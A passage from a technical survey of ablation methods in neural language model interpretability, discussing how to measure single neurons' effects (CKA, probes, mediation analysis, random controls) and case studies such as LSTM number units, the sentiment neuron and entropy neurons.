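where $\| \cdot \|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take four sentences with the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Zeroing the second coordinate destroys all the information about number, yet CKA is 0.99995. Reversing its sign in every sentence turns each singular into a plural and each plural into a singular, and CKA is exactly 1. This is because CKA ignores rotations and reflections, which makes it suitable for comparing two networks whose coordinates don't correspond. For a single neuron it is close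 to useless.

A probe for number is more sensitive. When a probe trained on the intact vectors is applied to the ablated ones, its accuracy drops from 100% to 50% if the second coordinate is set to zero, and to 0% if the sign is reversed. Retraining the probe on the ablated vectors gives 50% accuracy in the first case and 100% in the second, because reversing the sign only changes how number is encoded. The original probe shows whether a component tuned to the intact network could still read the property. The retrained probe shows whether the property is still encoded, but neither probe shows whether the network uses it.

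Even when a probe trained before the intervention becomes less accurate, the representation may be intact. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku solutions, then trained probes to detect whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box. The probes were trained on boards that contained only the starting clues. On fuller boards their accuracy fell towards zero, but in the middle layers they still gave higher scores to the digits that were present than to those that were absent. Accuracy fell because the probes' thresholds didn't suit boards on which almost every digit was present, not because the representation had deteriorated. An ablation that merely shifted all the activations could also lower a probe's accuracy without damaging the representation.

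Researchers can also project the representation onto a direction that stands for a concept. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, did this for emotions in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They had it respond to everyday events in six emotions, such as anger and fear. For each event, they subtracted the average activation over the six emotions to remove the event's content. In each layer, they then averaged the remainders for each emotion over the events and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $v$ for that emotion. They scored the strength of an emotion by projecting the last token's residual stream onto $v$ in each layer and summing over the layers.

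To find the neurons responsible, they computed each MLP neuron's contribution to the direction,

$$c_j = g_j \, (w_j \cdot v)$$

where $g_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ its output weights. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons in every layer while the model responded to new events. The score fell steeply with two and then four neurons per layer, and levelled off after that, even when they zeroed 128. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few neurons dominate the expression of emotion.

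Part of this result follows from how the score is calculated. A neuron with an activation of 3 and an alignment $w_j \cdot v$ of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the projection, and zeroing it removes that 1.5 at its own layer, whether or not the neuron affects the model's behaviour. The neurons were ranked by this same quantity, so zeroing the top ones was almost certain to produce the steepest fall. The experiment does show that later layers did not make up for the whole loss and that the ranking carried over to new events. But a lower score doesn't mean that the replies became less emotional. There is better evidence that the directions themselves matter, because adding them to layers 11 to 20 produced the intended emotion in 91% of replies to new events, with no instruction to express it. Measuring emotion in the replies after ablation would have tested the neurons in the same way.

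### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers can apply any of these measures to a total effect, which causal mediation analysis splits into a direct effect and an indirect effect through a mediator. In the standard example, a drug treats a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin is the mediator because it in turn affects the disease.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, an edit to the sentence plays the part of the drug and a neuron plays the part of the aspirin. The study concerns gender bias in GPT-2. Its prompts include $x$ = "The nurse said that", which the edit turns into $x'$ = "The man said that", and the outcome is the ratio

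$$y(x) = \frac{p(\text{he} \mid x)}{p(\text{she} \mid x)}$$

With $a(x)$ for the neuron's activation on $x$, the effects are

$$TE = \frac{y(x')}{y(x)} - 1$$

$$NIE = \frac{y(x \mid do(a := a(x')))}{y(x)} - 1$$

$$NDE = \frac{y(x' \mid do(a := a(x)))}{y(x)} - 1$$

averaged over sentences. The natural indirect effect (NIE) comes from an ordinary patch of the "man" value into the "nurse" run. The natural direct effect (NDE) comes from the reverse: the prompt says "man", but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value. In the example, the ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1, so the total effect is about 93.

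The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if switching the neuron makes the same difference in both sentences. In the earlier example of two neurons, p and q, the support for a plural verb was the larger of their values. Editing "the boy" to "the boys" raises the support from 0 to 1. Switching p alone (the indirect effect) also raises it to 1, and so does making the edit with p held at 0 (the direct effect), because q is enough. Measured as plain differences, both effects are 1, so they add up to twice the total. If the support is instead the smaller of the two values, both effects are 0, although the total is still 1. In the study, the effects did approximately add up for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, but this isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network.

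The study's neurons are coordinates of each layer's output at the profession word. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of all the single neurons add up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons at once has an effect of 112.3. The paper interprets this as a sign that neurons work in synergy, but the choice of measure must account for some of the gap. A ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so if neurons add to the logit difference, their effects on the ratio multiply. Many small effects that sum to 4.0 would combine to as much as $e^4 - 1$, or about 54, without any interaction between neurons, and averaging over sentences with effects of different sizes could push the figure higher. However, the paper reports that its findings were robust to other measures of bias.

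### Neurons that change only the confidence

The treatment can also be a change to the neuron instead of a change to the sentence, with a later component as the mediator. The neuron's direct effect is then the effect that remains when the researcher holds that component at the value it had without the change.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* to study a puzzle in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Some of its neurons have unusually large output weights, which training normally discourages unless they are useful. Yet multiplying these weights by the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the stream into logits, shows almost no effect on the logits, because the weights point in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Earlier researchers had named these entropy neurons because increasing their activations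 changed the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary.

Just before the unembedding, layer normalisation subtracts the stream's mean and divides the stream by its standard deviation. Suppose the part of the stream that the unembedding reads has length 5, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 12 at right angles to it, in a direction the unembedding ignores. The stream's length grows to 13, so after normalisation the readable part is 5/13 as large as before, leaving aside the subtraction of the mean. Every logit difference shrinks by the same factor, so a margin of 3.0 becomes about 1.2, and the model becomes less confident without changing how it ranks the words.

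To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its mean and compared two effects on the loss $L$. Let $s$ be the final residual stream, $s_{-i}$ the same stream after the ablation of neuron $i$, and $W_U$ the unembedding:

$$TE(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\, L(W_U\, LN(s)) - L(W_U\, LN(s_{-i})) \,\big|$$

$$DE(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\, L(W_U\, LN(s)) - L(W_U\, LN_{s}(s_{-i})) \,\big|$$

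$LN$ is the ordinary normalisation, while $LN_s$ divides by the standard deviation of the intact stream, which the ablation does not change. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. For some of these six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Similar neurons also appeared in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

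Ablating entropy neurons rarely changes the predicted token, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed them. A researcher would also have missed them with direct logit attribution, a common shortcut that multiplies a neuron's output weights by the unembedding and treats the normalisation as fixed. Ablating an entropy neuron does change the margin between "greet" and "greets", but so does ablating a number neuron, so a researcher who measured only that margin might have mistaken an entropy neuron for a number neuron.

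The absolute value in the formulas also matters, because a signed average would partly cancel effects in opposite directions. When Stolfo and colleagues limited one entropy neuron in GPT-2 to its average activation, the loss fell a little on tokens the model predicted correctly and rose where it gave a wrong token high probability. The neuron therefore acts as a hedge against such errors. It is especially active in repeated text, where GPT-2 assigns a very high probability to the next token, and limiting it there lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

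The same paper describes another class, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Finding them required a different measure, in which Stolfo and colleagues held that part of the logits fixed instead of the normalisation. One of these neurons, in the model Pythia 410M, suppresses common words. Measured by KL divergence, it brings the model's predictions closer to the overall word frequencies, although its effect on the logits alone would suggest the opposite. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model otherwise predicting common words even more often than they occur.

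### Comparing with random neurons

To check that an effect is not just what any disturbance would cause, researchers usually ablate randomly chosen neurons in the same way.

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other languages, then zeroed the 5% of neurons most involved in English grammar. Accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones fell by about 3%, compared with less than 1% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. Zeroing selected coordinates of the layers' outputs also lowered accuracy, but zeroing random coordinates lowered it by virtually the same amount. Without the random controls, both experiments would have looked like evidence of grammar units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a difference between selected and random coordinates in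 their seven models, so the coordinate result may not hold for other networks.

The random neurons should come from the same layers as the selected ones, in the same proportions. If the selected neurons are mostly in influential layers and the random ones are spread over the whole network, the comparison measures the effect of the layers as much as that of the neurons. In the gender study, the word embeddings and the first layer had the largest effects, whereas Issam and colleagues found that ablating output coordinates did more damage when the relevant units were in the last layers, which they attribute to the lack of later layers that could repair it. It also makes sense to match the size of the activations and output weights, because a random neuron that is almost always inactive is too weak a baseline.

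The number of random groups used for comparison limits how strong the conclusion can be. If a selected group does more damage than all five random groups, there is a 1 in 6 probability that this happened by chance. With 100 random groups, the probability is 1 in 101. Replication helps, and Issam and colleagues tested 15 language pairs, but using one model and five random seeds is still a weak test.

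For single neurons, a researcher can avoid sampling by ablating every neuron in the layer and computing a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which one neuron's effect exceeds the average. If ablating a neuron lowers the margin by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a neuron that lowers it by 0.30 has a z-score of 5.6. A z-score that high would almost never occur if the effects were normally distributed, but they rarely are. Typically most are near zero and a few are large, and the large ones inflate the standard deviation. The neuron's rank is therefore worth reporting alongside its z-score.

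Testing every neuron can produce many false positives. BERT base has 36,864 MLP neurons, so a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 1,840 of them even if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here requires a z-score of about 4.8. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged neurons. Alternatively, the researcher can choose neurons using one set of sentences and measure their effects using another. This also corrects for luck in the ranking, since top-ranked neurons tend to owe part of their rank to it.

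Even after these corrections, a statistically significant effect may be too small to matter. An ablation has a definite result on each sentence, and hardly any neuron has an average effect of exactly zero, so with enough sentences almost every neuron's effect will be significant. Comparing a neuron's effect with those of other neurons is more informative.

### Comparing with other behaviour

A neuron can pass all these tests and still not be specific to the property under study, because it may be important for everything. Researchers can test for this by measuring the effect of the same ablation on something it should not affect.

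Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the effects of an intervention on two cells of the same Sudoku board. Each output token of their model places one digit in one cell. They found 91 neurons in the last MLP layer that become active when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. They tested these neurons on 1,000 boards where two cells had reached that state. For the cell the model was about to fill, they replaced the activation of the corresponding neuron, or pair of neurons, with the mean. The logit of the correct placement in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the correct placement in the other cell rose by 0.66. Both logit changes come from the same forward pass, so a general disturbance cannot explain the difference between them.

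Comparing logits was important because, measured by probability, the ablation would have seemed to affect both cells strongly. The intact model had split its probability roughly evenly between the two placements, so when one lost 0.59, most of that probability must have gone to the other.

The choice of margin also matters for these neurons. Each one raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount. Earlier layers have already ranked the right digit first in 98.8% of cases, and the neuron only promotes the cell as the next one to fill. A researcher who measured the margin between the right digit and a wrong digit in the same cell would probably have concluded that these neurons do nothing.

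Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into four domains, according to the brain network thought to support each in humans. For every task, they used a fast approximation to patching to select the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects (between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They then patched those neurons while the model worked on a different task. For example, while the model computed 86 + 15, they might set the neurons selected for subject–verb agreement to the values those neurons take on 86 + 16.

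On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The pattern varied between domains:

| Domain of the patched neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
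| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

To test these differences, Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels of the tasks 10,000 times and counted how often a difference as large appeared by chance. The differences were statistically significant for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning, but not for social reasoning (p = 0.074).

As a control, this kind of patch cannot detect a dependence on a constant activation, as Yavuz's 12 neurons showed, whereas zeroing can. Han and colleagues also tried zeroing, but in only one model. Removing a domain's neurons this way lowered scores by 1.5 to 8.5 points on tasks within the domain and by only 0.6 to 0.7 points on tasks in other domains. The effects were much smaller than with patching, which actively pushes the model towards the wrong answer, but they were still specific.

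The specificity depends on the size of the group. In the same model, patching the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and almost 17 points across domains. Since all these figures are accuracies, they could understate the damage to other domains. For example, a patch that halved the model's margin on every arithmetic problem without reversing any answers would not change accuracy.

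## What has ablating single units shown in recurrent networks?

An LSTM language model can have as few as a thousand or so units, so it is practical to ablate every one instead of guessing which ones matter. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) did this with a model trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They fixed each of its 1,300 hidden units (two layers of 650) at zero in turn and tested whether the model still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

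The test sentences followed templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. In the simplest template, the verb comes straight after its subject, as in "the boy greets". Other templates separate the two with adverbs, a name ("near Pat") or a second noun ("near the car").

### The two number units

Units 776 and 988 stood out clearly enough to identify without a z-score. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, with all units intact and with each of these two zeroed. A dash marks a drop of less than 10%, for which the paper gives no exact figure.

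| Example | Intact | 776 zeroed | 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
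| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Natural sentences, mixed types | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Zeroing unit 776 seriously reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and zeroing unit 988 did so only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. Zeroing any other unit did not consistently bring accuracy close to chance on the hard sentences, in which the second noun differs in number from the subject. The two units also serve as controls for each other, because if zeroing 776 had merely disturbed the network, it should have reduced accuracy for singular subjects too.

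The model may still have had some information despite its accuracy of 48%. If it had simply followed the last noun, it would have got nearly every sentence like "the boys near the car" wrong, so something must still have favoured the plural verb about half the time. One possibility is the singular unit, which was still working and had not registered a singular subject. Another is word frequency, since "greet" is also the infinitive and so is more common than "greets".

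### How a unit carries number past another noun

At each word $t$, an LSTM unit updates its cell value $C_t$ and its hidden activation $h_t$ as follows:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates, and $\tilde{C}_t$ is a candidate for the new cell value, between −1 and 1, which the network computes from the current word and its own previous state. The next table follows an idealised plural unit through "the boys near the car", with invented values. (Real gates never quite reach 0 or 1.)

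| Word | $f_t$ | $i_t$ | $\tilde{C}_t$ | $C_t$ | $o_t$ | $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.72 |

At "boys" the forget gate clears the old content and the input gate lets in −0.9, which stands for "plural". From "near" onwards the forget gate keeps the stored value and the input gate blocks new input. At "car" the candidate value is 0.8, but the input gate multiplies it by zero. The output gate opens at "car" because the model has to predict the verb next. If the output weights from this unit are −2 for "greet" and 2 for "greets", the activation of −0.72 adds about 2.9 to the margin for "greet".

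With "boy" as the subject, the input gate of this idealised unit stays closed, so the cell and the hidden activation remain at 0. Zeroing the unit then changes nothing, which explains why an ablation can hurt performance on plural subjects but not on singular ones. Because the unit's inactive value is 0, zero is also a sensible replacement value here, as it is for a ReLU neuron.

Lakretz and colleagues plotted the gates and cells of the two real units and found that both follow this scheme, with negative values standing for plural in unit 776 and for singular in unit 988. The only exception was that the input gate stays partly open for one word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car keys", where the second noun determines the number. The output weights also fit the scheme, since both units have clearly separated weights to singular and plural verbs,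 which was not the case for two arbitrary units.

The claim about these two units rests on an ablation, a record of their activity at each word, and output weights that would turn that activity into the right verb. Few claims about single neurons have all three kinds of support.

### The syntax unit

To open and close its gates at the right words, the network needs some information about where the subject ends and where the verb should come. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure by training a linear regression on all the hidden units to predict how many phrases are still open at each word. They balanced the data so that the number of open phrases did not simply grow with the position in the sentence. The regression explained 85% of the variance, and a small set of units had unusually large weights.

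The activity of one of these, unit 1150, consistently rises from the subject to the verb and falls abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights to the forget gates of the number units, 776 and 988, lie 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean of all the other recurrent weights into the same gates, and its weights to their input gates lie 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates open and the input gates shut, so the number units keep the information they hold. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, they can take in new information.

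Most of the evidence for this mechanism is not causal. The regression and the activity plots are correlational. The weights show that unit 1150 can influence the gates, but not how much the gates depend on it once dozens of other inputs are added. The only intervention was to ablate all the syntax units together, which does not isolate the effect of unit 1150. Compared with ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size, this significantly reduced accuracy on the natural sentences and on three of the four hard conditions with a second noun (p between 0.034 and less than 0.001). The result for the fourth was borderline (p = 0.052).

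The search over single units had already included zeroing unit 1150, and the effect was not comparable to that of zeroing either number unit. If unit 1150 alone held the number units' gates in position, zeroing it should have damaged agreement for both singular and plural subjects. Perhaps other units or the gates' own bias terms are enough to keep the gates roughly in position. A sharper test would be to make unit 1150 negative at "near" and check whether the plural unit then loses the number of "boys" when the network reaches "car".

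### What the two units leave out

No single unit was essential for short sentences. Removing any one unit lowered accuracy by less than 10% when the verb came straight after the subject, or after "probably" or "most probably". To find out where else the network keeps the number of the subject, Lakretz and colleagues removed units 776 and 988 from the data, trained a linear classifier on the remaining activity at the subject, and applied it without retraining to the words that followed. In sentences with two nouns of different number, the classifier remained fairly accurate as far as the second "the", but its AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell to zero at the second noun. It was then consistently wrong, because the other units now encoded the number of the second noun, "car", instead of the subject, "boys".

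They found ten of these short-range units in the second layer, with output weights that separate singular from plural verbs as the number units' do. Zeroing all ten at once harmed performance on the short sentences significantly more than zeroing random groups of ten, of which they tested 1,000. The network thus has two ways of producing the right verb. In an easy sentence either can work without the other, so ablating one unit at a time doesn't reveal them. The long-range units were therefore decisive in some sentences but not in others.

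On natural sentences, zeroing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing the singular unit made no marked difference. A researcher who used only this test set would have found the plural unit and missed the singular one. The set mixes many kinds of sentence, so an effect confined to a few kinds can disappear in the average.

Zeroing units one at a time could also miss units that matter only in combination, or whose function zero doesn't switch off. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, raise both objections and try a different search on the same LSTM. They replace the hidden state $h$ with

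$$\hat{h} = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b$$

where $m$ contains a 1 for every unit to be changed and a 0 for the others, $b$ contains the new values, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Gradient descent learns both $m$ and $b$. The aim is to make the model prefer the wrong verb form while changing as few units as possible.

Changing a handful of units at every word was enough to reverse the preference in more than 99% of sentences. The search selected unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. This supports the earlier finding, since a quite different method identified the same two units out of 1,300. But every run also selected units 79 and 498, both in the first layer, which zeroing had not identified. Reversing a preference also goes further than an ablation tries to go. In one direction, the search set unit 776, which takes negative values after plural subjects, to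 0.52 rather than zero.

When De Cao and colleagues allowed changes only at the subject, the search instead selected about five units, all in the first layer, and reversed 88.8% of the preferences. Neither unit 776 nor unit 988 was among those selected, probably because the cell still holds "plural" when the output gate opens three words later, even if $h_t$ was changed at "boys". De Cao and colleagues suspect that the units they found set up the memory and that other units, or the cells, then hold it. An experimenter who tested unit 776 only at the subject might conclude that it plays no role in agreement.

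### Twenty Italian models

A single network could have developed number units by chance. The 2019 paper mentions that its main findings also held for retrained versions of the English model, and Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They took an existing Italian LSTM and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. In each network, they ranked all 1,300 units by how much damage zeroing each one did, then zeroed the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

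With a plural subject and a singular noun in between, performance fell to chance in every model after ablating fewer than four units, and after two on average. In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit stored number in the way described above, though the unit and its code differed from model to model. In 7 models the unit was "bipolar", with one sign for singular and the other for plural, so one unit handled both numbers, which the English model divides between two units. Unit 815 of the original Italian network, for example, is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones.

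Zeroing still more units took performance on plural subjects below chance, meaning the models mostly produced the singular verb. Singular is apparently their default, and the number units mainly signal plural. Below-chance performance can thus show which answer the rest of the network tends to produce.

The same held for gender. In "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" (the boy next to the woman is short), the adjective has to be masculine to agree with "ragazzo", although the feminine "donna" is closer. Zeroing three units reduced average performance on such sentences across the 20 models to 0.56 for masculine subjects and 0.52 for feminine ones, where 0.5 is chance. The models had no default gender comparable to the default number.

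Lakretz and colleagues then used this mechanism to predict how intact networks would behave. If only a unit or two can carry number over a distance, the network should have trouble carrying two numbers at once. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", those units hold the number of "boy" until "knows", so the network has no reliable way to carry the number of "farmer" past "fathers" to "watches". The model did make systematic errors on such inner verbs, scoring below chance. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance. The model's failure is good evidence for this account of the number units because it was found without ablation, so it can't be a result of setting activations to zero or creating unnatural combinations of them.

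### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described the best-known single unit in a recurrent network in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, then used the final cell values as input to a simple classifier that separated positive film reviews from negative ones. The values of one unit formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment.

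They also intervened on the unit by fixing its value while the model generated text. The reviews were favourable when it was held at 1 and mostly complaints when it was held at −1. The evidence is a set of printed samples, some of them mixed. One review generated at −1 begins "great product but no seller". The unit clearly influences what the model writes, but they don't report how often the change worked or compare it with holding another unit at an extreme value.

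Two years later, *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested the stronger conclusion by deleting the unit from the classifier's input and retraining the classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent on four sets of reviews.

| Input to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
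| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron made almost no difference, and on one dataset accuracy even rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The other 4,095 units therefore contain plenty of information about sentiment, and Radford and colleagues were wrong to locate nearly all of it in one place. (A hundred numbers against one is not an even contest, though. That a single unit comes close to a hundred others is itself remarkable.)

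But neither experiment ablated the neuron inside the language model. Donnelly and Roegiest changed only the inputs to a separate classifier, and a retrained classifier can use any other source of the same information. The language model's weights are fixed, so it cannot adapt in this way and may depend heavily on the sentiment neuron when it writes reviews, even though a new classifier does not need it. The two results are compatible, and they leave open whether the neuron is necessary for the model's own predictions.

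Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the classifier is fragile when it reads the units only at the end of the text. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each test sentence lowered the full classifier's accuracy on the Stanford dataset from 91.76% to 52.17%. When the classifier instead used each unit's average over the whole text, its accuracy stayed at about 89%. The final values reflect the most recent words more than the whole text, which fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment.

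### Neurons in translation encoders

In a translation system, researchers can measure what a neuron contributes to whole sentences, which is a broader test than accuracy on a single grammatical contrast. For *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Three models translated English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and another three copied English. In each model, a two-layer LSTM with 500 units per layer encodes the English sentence, and a decoder generates the output.

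They started from the idea that an important neuron should have a counterpart in other models. Their main score for neuron $i$ of model $m$ is its strongest correlation with any neuron of any other model:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left| \rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'}) \right|$$

To test the ranking, they ran the encoder as usual, then set some of its top-layer units to zero at every word before starting the decoder. This left the encoder's recurrent computation undisturbed. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the 50 highest-ranked neurons, a tenth of the layer, lowered the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100) by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons lowered it by only 2 to 3 points.

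The ranking evidently finds neurons that matter, but many of them encode something other than grammar. In that model, a word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance in the top neuron's activation. Part of the damage presumably came from depriving the decoder of information about its position in the sentence. Bau and colleagues also erased directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that were shared between models. Removing five of these lowered the score by 15 points, about as much as removing 50 neurons, so even in an LSTM, single neurons were not the most efficient places to intervene.

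Their other experiment changed the content of the translation instead of damaging it. They looked for neurons whose activation predicts a property such as the tense of the translated verb, then set one of these neurons to a chosen value at the source word. They tried different values along the line through the neuron's average activations for past and present. Changing one neuron turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. The best setting for past to present lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Of 1,225 past-tense words, 311 no longer corresponded to any tensed word, which accounts for most of the failures, and only 85 remained past.

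The best success rate was 37% for number and 21% for gender, each with five neurons. Changing more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues conjecture that these properties are spread over more of the network than tense is. The low success rates could also mean that the neurons were the wrong ones, since they were selected based on prediction.

Bau and colleagues also used some values far outside the range the decoder had ever received. Each $h_t$ lies between −1 and 1 because it is the product of a number between 0 and 1 and a number between −1 and 1. To turn "supported" into a present-tense verb, they set the tense neuron to −20 in one French example and −50 in a Chinese one, though 0 was enough in Spanish. An intervention at −50 shows that the decoder's weights connect this neuron to tense, but it's poor evidence of how much the neuron contributes at its normal values. They note that overly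 strong changes to number (singular or plural) produced nonsense in the right grammatical form.

### Gates in state-space models

Most current language models are transformers, but recurrent networks have returned in the form of state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a compressed state from token to token. A gate called Δ sets how strongly each token overwrites that state. Every channel, or coordinate, has its own Δ in the first version of Mamba, while Mamba-2 shares one Δ across a group of channels called a head.

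Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied channels and heads whose Δ is unusually high at the marker that opens a text. They ablated these in groups rather than singly, but their results bear on how well a gate's activity indicates its function. In Mamba-2 models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, suppressing the output of the selected heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Interfering with the heads' response to the input through Δ changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, even though the heads had been selected for their high Δ.

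The interventions on Δ left it at a typical or default value, so they removed only its variation from token to token, whereas suppressing the output removed everything the heads contribute. The gap resembles the one for Yavuz's 12 neurons, which mattered when zeroed but not when given their usual values. In the first version of Mamba, where the intervention set Δ to zero, the loss just after the opening marker did rise substantially, by 1.7 to 3.0 nats. For the number units of an LSTM, the corresponding experiment would be to hold the input or forget gate at its average value and test whether the LSTM still gets agreement right.

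Jiang and Zhang also found that a second group of Mamba-2 heads, which barely overlapped with the first, had at least as large an effect on the text just after the opening marker. The first group was still specific in its effect on retrieval. When the larger Mamba-2 model had to retrieve a fact from a 1,024-token text, ablating this group reduced its successes from 30 out of 30 to none, while ablating other heads with similarly high Δ values did no harm. In the first version of Mamba, ablating the equivalent control group also destroyed retrieval.

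## Do the neurons that encode a property also do the work?

Lakretz and colleagues found their number units by zeroing each unit of the network in turn, and then worked out what those units stored. Many researchers work in the opposite order, first looking for the neurons that best encode a property, such as the gender of a noun, and then assuming that the network uses them or testing whether it does. Bau and colleagues chose their tense, number and gender neurons this way, and had little success controlling number and gender.

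### Ranking neurons by what they encode

The 768 output coordinates of a BERT layer have too many subsets to test them all, so every ranking of neurons is an approximation. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear probe on the whole vector and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights. This ranking depends on how the training penalises large weights. Sajjad and colleagues explain that an L1 penalty (on absolute values) concentrates the weight on a few neurons, while an L2 penalty (on squares) spreads it over groups of correlated ones. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties together.

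Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020) used a probe that fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each class and assigns a new vector to the class that makes it most probable. Dropping coordinates from a Gaussian leaves another Gaussian, so the probe needs training only once to work on any subset of neurons. They ranked neurons greedily, starting with the best single neuron and repeatedly adding the one that improved the probe most.

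Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, add a ranking that needs no probe. If $q_j(z)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ over all words with the value $z$, such as "feminine", the neuron's score is

$$r_j = \sum_{z, z'} |q_j(z) - q_j(z')|$$

The three methods can disagree even in a very small case. Here are three invented neurons:

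| Neuron | Average for singular | Average for plural | Standard deviation within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| b (a near copy of a) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| c | 18 | 20 | 10 |

Ranking neurons by class averages puts c first because its singular and plural averages are 2 apart, even though it barely separates the two classes. A linear probe gives c a tiny weight and either splits the rest between a and b or gives most of it to one of them. The greedy Gaussian method picks a or b first. It may then rank c above the other one, which adds almost no information because a and b are copies. If the network uses only b, a researcher who trusts the greedy ranking could miss b.

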